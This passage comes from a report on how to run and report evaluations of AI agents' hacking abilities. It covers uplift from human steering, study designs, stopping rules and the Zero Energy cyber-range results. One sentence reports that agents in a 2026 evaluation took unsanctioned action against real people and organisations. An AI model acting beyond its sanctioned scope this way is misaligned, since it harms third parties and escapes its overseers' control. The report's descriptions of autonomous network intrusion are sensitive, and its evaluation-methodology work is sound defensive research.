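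The AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much the people mattered. Suppose an attack has five critical decisions. If the agent makes each one correctly 70% of the time, it gets all five right in 17% of attacks. A person who is right 95% of the time gets all five right in 77%. The AI could do 90% of the work in both cases. If everything else went equally well, the attack would still succeed more than four times as often with the person making those decisions.

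Both sides have a point because they care about different quantities. Autonomous runs measure the agent's own success rate, while the concern about real attackers is about uplift, meaning how much better people do with the AI than without it. A steered success rate on its own measures neither. The table shows three hypothetical situations in which a person and an agent together solve 64% of the challenges, the same share as in AutoPenBench.

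| Situation | Agent alone | Person alone | Together | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert does most of the work | 5% | 60% | 64% | 4 points |
| The agent does most of the work | 62% | 5% | 64% | 59 points |
| Each needs the other | 21% | 20% | 64% | 44 points |

A policy of withholding the model would hardly reduce the danger in the expert's case, but it would remove most of the danger in the other two.

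AutoPenBench's autonomous agent solved only 21% of the tasks, which rules out the situation in which the agent does most of the work. The other two situations remain possible because nobody tested the operator alone.

### A design with four arms

An evaluator needs four test conditions, or arms, to separate these quantities: the agent alone, the agent with fixed hints, the agent with a person steering it, and a person without AI. None of the four studies had all of them.

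| Study | Agent alone | Person with AI | Person without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPenBench | Yes | Yes | No |
| ExploitBench | Yes, with the patch as a fixed hint | No | No |
| Campus competition | Yes | Yes | No |
| NeuroGrid | No | Yes | Yes, but teams chose their group |

The evaluator should assign people at random to work with or without the AI, so that the two groups differ only by chance in skill and motivation. Both groups should have the same time limit, ordinary tools and internet access, excluding AI systems. The operators must not know the solutions. The agent should use the same model, scaffold and budget in all three arms that include it, because otherwise the effect of a better scaffold could be mistaken for the effect of steering.

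Testers need to record each person's skill before the test, because the results may be very different for novices and experts.

| Arm | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | 5% | 60% |
| Person steers the agent | 35% | 75% |
| Agent alone | 40% | 40% |
| Agent with fixed hints | 55% | 55% |

Steering the agent raises novices' success rate by 30 points and experts' by 15, compared with working without it. Compared with the agent running alone, experts raise the success rate by 35 points, while novices lower it by 5, perhaps because they send the agent after false leads. A novice who was able to set up the agent and then left it alone would therefore gain 35 points instead of 30. Instructions to participants should allow them to let the agent run without interference, as a real attacker could.

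An average over all participants would depend on who took part. In the example, the average uplift is 27 points with 80% novices and 18 points with 20% novices. Neither number would apply to a different mix of participants.

The fixed-hint arm shows how much of the benefit comes from information that anyone could write down in advance. In the example, the hints add 15 points. If they contain the same advice that experts usually give, the further 20 points that experts add come from giving the right advice at the right time. If the hints contain less, some of those 20 points reflect the missing information. Evaluators can reduce this problem by basing the hints on what experts say while steering a few practice runs that don't count towards the results.

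Evaluators can also divide the steered arm by the kind of help they allow. One group of operators might only restart the agent or tell it to continue, a second might also point out leads, and a third might correct errors and supply steps. This would show whether a model needs only persistence from its operator or also expertise. Evaluators need to log every intervention for this comparison, and they should count each restart as a new attempt.

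The main obstacle is the number of people needed. If people solve 30% of the challenges without AI and 50% with it, and each person attempts one challenge, a study needs about 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving each person several challenges reduces this number, but less than proportionally, because a skilled person tends to do well on all of them. With five challenges each and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, about 36 people per group would be enough. Analysing novices and experts separately would require about 36 of each per group.

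A cheaper design has each person work both with and without AI, on different challenges. Comparing people with themselves removes most of the variation in skill between people. But if everyone works without AI first, they may do better later because of practice or worse because they are tired. People who use the AI first could also learn things from it that help them on later challenges without it. Evaluators should randomise the order and which challenges each person attempts with the AI, and check whether people who used the AI first did better without it than those who started without it.

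## How evaluators should run and report such tests

Anyone who runs a hacking test can state exactly what they ran, though few evaluators have the resources for a four-arm study with randomly assigned participants. Much of the confusion described so far came from missing details, such as how many attempts failed, what "pass@3" meant or who wrote the nudges.

### A minimum report for each model and challenge

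The example in the right-hand column is invented.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Successes out of valid runs, with an interval | 2 of 9 valid runs (95% exact interval 3% to 60%) |
| Number of runs | The plan, and any departure from it | 10 planned, 10 started |
| Invalid runs | Their number and cause, and the rule for them | 1 server failure, excluded under a rule set before the test; 2 of 10 if it counts as a failure |
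| Budget | The limit, and how many failures reached it | 50 million tokens; 4 failures at the limit |
| System | Model version, test dates, safeguards, settings and scaffold | Pre-release version, 3 to 5 March, safeguards off, standard scaffold |
| Milestones | How many valid runs reached each one | 9 found the service, 6 got in, 2 finished |
| Human involvement | Every intervention, with its time and wording | None |
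| Evidence | Who checked the successes, and who can see the transcripts | Two reviewers; transcripts open to approved researchers |

Evaluators must set the rule for excluding invalid runs before anyone sees a result. An evaluator who decides afterwards can nearly always find a reason to drop a run with an unwelcome result.

These details take up little space. AISI notes under one chart in its April report on Mythos Preview that each score averages five runs of up to 50 million tokens. In the caption of another chart, it states that models up to Claude 4 Opus had ten runs per task and later models had five, so readers can tell that the newest scores rest on fewer runs.

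Stopping a run is also a human intervention. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Evaluators have to watch for such behaviour and may need to end a run early. If they exclude stopped runs as invalid, they may remove the most aggressive attempts, which could also be the most likely to succeed. Evaluators should therefore report runs stopped for safety on a separate line.

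Transcripts of successful attacks can contain working exploits, so evaluators often can't publish them. They can still publish when each run reached each milestone and let outside reviewers read the full logs under supervision. AISI's open-source tool, Transect, helps reviewers follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

### Wording that fits the evidence

Many readers will see only one sentence about a result, so that sentence should include the number of runs.

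| Evidence | Avoid | Write |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 runs | "Cannot solve the challenge" | "Not solved in 2 runs; success rates up to 84% are not excluded" |
| 1 of 10 runs | "Solves the challenge" | "Solved in 1 of 10 runs (95% interval 0.3% to 45%)" |
| 5 of 5 runs | "Solves it every time" | "Solved in all 5 runs; success rates down to 48% are not excluded" |
| 3 of 10 against 6 of 10 | "Twice as successful" | "3 and 6 successes in 10 runs each, too few to establish a difference" |
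| Four of five milestones in the best of 10 runs | "Almost solved" | "Not solved in 10 runs; one run reached the fourth of five milestones" |
| Success after a person named the vulnerable service | "Solved with light guidance" | "Solved after a person identified the vulnerable service; not tested without this help" |
| 61 successes, 39 server failures | "61% success rate" | "Solved in all 61 valid runs; 61% if the 39 interrupted runs count as failures" |

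Evaluators should state the budget in the same sentence as the result whenever it could have affected the outcome, as in "not solved in 2 runs of up to 50 million tokens".

No number of failed runs justifies saying that a model "cannot" complete a task. Bringing the upper limit on its success rate below 10% takes 36 failures in 36 runs, so an evaluator whose decision depends on that threshold should plan for that many runs before starting.

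### Where to spend a limited number of runs

A sensible plan is to have every agent attempt every challenge once, then repeat the challenges where more runs could change a conclusion. These include near misses, challenges on which the agents' results differ, and any challenge behind a headline claim, such as the first success by any model.

Suppose an evaluator can do 200 runs for the two example agents used earlier, which solve 40% and 50% of 40 challenges on average. The screening pass takes 80 runs. The agents' results will differ on about 12 challenges, and five more runs of each agent on those 12 use the remaining 120.

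The evaluator should calculate success rates for the repeated challenges from the new runs alone. If an agent solves a challenge in 10% of its runs, and the evaluator repeats it because the agent happened to solve it during screening, five new runs will show a success rate of 10% on average. Including the screening run raises that average to 25%, because the evaluator would not have repeated the challenge without that success.

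Selective repeats are also a poor way to rank agents. If the evaluator uses the new runs for those 12 challenges and treats the agents as equal on the other 28, the measured gap averages about 4 points instead of the true 10. This happens because the better agent also has an advantage on many of the challenges where both happened to get the same result, and the calculation sets that advantage to zero. The screening pass alone gives the correct gap on average, with a standard error of 8.5 points. Spreading all 200 runs evenly over the 40 challenges reduces the standard error to about 5.6 points. Evaluators who mainly want a ranking should therefore repeat every challenge equally, and should concentrate runs on particular challenges only if those are what they want to learn about.

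Evaluators should give both agents the same number of repeats on each chosen challenge. If only the new model gets another 20 attempts at a challenge that no model had solved before, a success may be due to the extra attempts.

The evaluator should write the rule down before the screening pass. The rule could be, "We will run both agents five more times on every challenge where their results differ, and 20 more times on any challenge that only one of them solves and that no earlier model has solved."

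### Rules for stopping

Stopping at the first success overstates the success rate even if the evaluator limits the number of runs. For example, if the true rate is 30% and the limit is three runs, the reported rate (successes divided by runs) will average about 45%.

| Outcome | Probability | Reported fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the first run | 30% | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Success on the second run | 21% | 1 of 2 (50%) |
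| Success on the third run | 14.7% | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Three failures | 34.3% | 0 of 3 (0%) |

The average of the reported fractions, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.3 × 1 + 0.21 × 1/2 + 0.147 × 1/3 = 45%. Under this rule, only one estimate is correct on average for every possible success rate. It uses the result of the first run, 100% or 0%, and ignores the second and third runs.

Dividing total successes by total runs across many challenges removes the bias if every challenge has the same success rate. If the rates differ, hard challenges get more runs and lower the result. For example, if the agent succeeds in 90% of runs on half of the challenges and 10% on the other half, its true average is 50%. The pooled figure would be about 33%, while averaging the fractions for each challenge would give 56%.

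An evaluator who wants to stop after a set number of successes can run the test until the second success and report 1/(n − 1) as the success rate, where n is the total number of runs. If the second success comes on run 8, the estimate is 1/7, or 14%. This method is correct on average, but only if the evaluator always continues until the second success, which can take a long time when successes are rare.

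Software can also end a series of runs automatically. AISI's *Early Stopping*, in the documentation for its testing software Inspect, suggests skipping the remaining repeats of a task after consistent results. If the rule is to stop after three identical results, a challenge that the agent solves in 10% of runs will end with three failures 73% of the time. Stopping early saves money, but after three failures evaluators should report "not solved in 3 runs; success rates up to 71% are not excluded".

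Stopping when the estimate is precise is safer than stopping when the result looks consistent. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* describes the method behind AISI's stopping tool, which can return to any challenge later. The method uses a hierarchical model and handles ordered outcomes, so an evaluator could apply it to milestones as well as complete successes.

### Zero Energy: a strong result on one network

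In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no attack route planted by its designers, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The agent starts without login details and must gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

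| Model | Successes in completed runs | Exact 95% interval | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. If that run counts as a failure, the lower end of the interval falls from 72% to 62%, but the model is clearly capable of solving the range either way.

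The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the most detailed press account of AISI's technical report, does not give the number of runs. That number hardly matters when comparing Sol with GPT-6.2 Astra, because even two failures against Astra's 12 successes would give a p-value of 0.011. It does matter for estimating Sol's own success rate, which would have an upper limit of 84% after two failures and 26% after 12.

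The evidence about this network is strong. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 50% chance of success per run, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be about 1 in 4,100. Nobody helped the models during the runs, and published solutions can't explain the result, since the internet was off and the models solved the range the first time AISI used it.

The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 23 completed runs attacked the same one. In an estimate of the share of similar networks the model could break into, they count as one success in one attempt, with an interval from 2.5% to 100%. Even that interval is valid only if AISI picked its network at random from the similar ones. Zero Energy is also small and has no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten systems, all of which are common in companies. Its designers switched off one Windows protection for technical reasons, and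 its software lacked recent security updates.

Results on other targets vary. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of runs on long attack scenarios and solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once, but solved none of the challenges in FrontierCyber's hardest category.

#### The misconfigured router

An error in the range's router let the models reach protected internal systems without first taking over the outward-facing machines. AISI calls this "assumed compromise". Security testers often start this way on purpose to find out what an intruder could do after getting in. The runs are therefore still useful, but they don't test what AISI had planned to test.

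More runs could not have revealed or corrected the error, because every run had the same router. If the models could get past the outer machines only half the time, their success rate on the intended range would be about 50% instead of nearly 100%. Nobody has measured how often they get past those machines. Mathur reports that the next version will test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

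The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI's advice to read the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the range as tested, since a better scaffold or a larger budget might make the models faster. But they are not a floor for the intended range, where the models would have had to do more.

#### The absent defenders

The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to notice the attack and respond. RAND recommends including active defenders in such tests. Their effect could be large because the runs took so long. If a security team had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder in any hour, a 15.4-hour run would go unnoticed 45% of the time and a 42.6-hour run 11% of the time. With no security team, both models solved the range in every completed run, but the slower one would do much worse against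 this team.

The true detection rates are unknown. An agent may spend much of its time analysing data on its own machine, where defenders can't see it, and it might attack more quietly if it knew someone was watching.

#### The unmeasured effect of steering

According to Help Net Security, AISI thinks a person steering the agent could improve the results. The success rate on this range is already nearly as high as it can go, so steering would mainly save time and money. It could make more difference at the missing first stage or against defenders. AISI did not measure uplift for human attackers.

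#### What the headlines made of it

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) bases its headline on a run that took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run, whose time is given in the text, took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* says the results show that both Astra models are far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may be true, but nobody had published the runs that would show it. AISI's April results for Mythos Preview come from The Last Ones, and AISI had only announced plans to test other developers' models on the new range, Zero Energy. The only comparison between models on Zero Energy is with GPT-5.6 Sol.

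### What published guidance covers

Happe and Cito end their survey of the field by recommending that researchers build on existing test targets instead of inventing new ones, include baselines, and report more than success rates. They also ask for qualitative analysis of what the agents did, which is the only way to find out why a run failed. Their advice is the most specific to hacking, but most of it concerns what to measure rather than how to draw conclusions from a few runs.

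Zhu, Jin and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025 in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. It focuses on whether a benchmark's tasks require the skills they are supposed to test, and whether a recorded success means that the agent completed the task. One benchmark they examined counted empty responses as successes. An easy precaution is to run an agent that does nothing and confirm that it scores zero. The checklist also covers reporting, including statistical uncertainty.

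The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part, issued two relevant documents in early 2026. *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), a draft from January, covers testing from the choice of objective and benchmark to the analysis and reporting of results. It is about automated tests, so evaluators who let people steer the agent need additional rules.

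*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3) followed in February. Like the earlier example with 40 challenges, it separates a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider pool of questions. NIST recommends considering statistical models that estimate both the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the AI models.

An evaluator could use the checklist to find faults in the target before the test, the NIST documents to plan and analyse the runs, and Happe and Cito's advice to decide what else to record. For near misses and human help, the evaluator still needs rules like those in the template above.

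### The objection that repeated runs cost too much

The cost per run varies widely between tests. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine benchmarks of various kinds, or $1.84 per run. At that price, $5,000 would pay for about 2,700 runs, compared with about 30 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra or 12 of GPT-6 Astra at their median costs on Zero Energy.

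Even on Zero Energy, repeats were probably a small part of the total cost. If the median cost per run is close to the average, the 23 successful runs cost about $6,700 in model fees, while the range took five months to design, build and secure. Running each model only twice would have saved most of the $6,700, but even if both runs had succeeded, the model's true success rate could have been as low as 16%.

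Time can limit testing more than money does. AISI says that tests are getting longer while rapid model releases leave less time to run them. Evaluators can save time by running several copies of the range at once. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and its 12 runs would not have fitted into those four days one after another. However, a temporary fault in the model's servers would affect all the runs under way at the time.

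Evaluators who can't afford more than two runs can still report them correctly by writing "not solved in 2 runs" instead of "cannot solve".

### The objection that results must stay secret

A detailed report might help attackers, and a published challenge may end up in later models' training data. Governments may also want to keep some tests secret. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for assessing the most advanced models' capabilities.

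Evaluators have good reason to keep exploits, targets and full transcripts secret. They have much less reason to withhold the number of runs, the budget or the rule for invalid runs, because none of these would help anyone attack a system. For example, they could report "Solved in 3 of 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens, without human help" and still keep the weakness secret.

Outsiders still can't check whether a secret target worked or whether a success was genuine. Evaluators can ask independent reviewers with the necessary clearance to examine a random sample of runs, including failures. They can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test plan before testing begins. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the plan's contents, but it no longer matches if someone changes the plan, so evaluators can later prove that they set their rules in advance.

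If evaluators keep even the number of runs and successes secret, they should make only modest public claims, because readers can't tell whether "the model showed advanced capabilities" refers to one lucky run or to twelve successes out of twelve.

### The objection that decisions can't wait

Sometimes one success is enough to act on. Suppose a precaution, such as delaying a release, does 1 unit of harm, and skipping it does 10 units of harm if the model has a dangerous ability. The precaution is then worth taking whenever the probability that the model has the ability is above 10%. Milner and colleagues found that transcripts supported about 69% of the successes on Cybench. If a similar share of successes were genuine in another test, a single unreviewed success would put the probability well above that threshold.

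A single success can justify a precaution, but it takes several failures to justify dropping it. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks it equally likely that the model has no chance of success and that it succeeds in 30% of runs. One failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 41%, which still justifies the precaution. Under these assumptions, the evaluator needs seven failures in a row to bring the probability below 10% and drop the precaution.

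A single success is enough when the decision depends on whether the model can do something at all, attackers could keep trying until it works, and a needless precaution does much less harm than a missed danger. Someone should still read the transcript before relying on the result, since that usually takes much less time than another run.

Claims about rankings or reliability need repeated runs, and expensive or irreversible measures also need more evidence. Temporary precautions allow time for these runs, which can show whether to keep the precautions.

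Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still urged organisations to act immediately. His advice includes exposing less to the internet, fixing vulnerabilities within hours and keeping tested backups. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he acknowledged that none of this was new. These measures also protect against human attackers, so they would be worthwhile even if the result did not apply to most networks.

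An organisation that waits for tests on many networks with active defenders might also get its answer only after attackers have models with these abilities. According to Help Net Security, Haigh expects openly available models to reach a comparable level during 2027, after which developers could no longer control who uses them.
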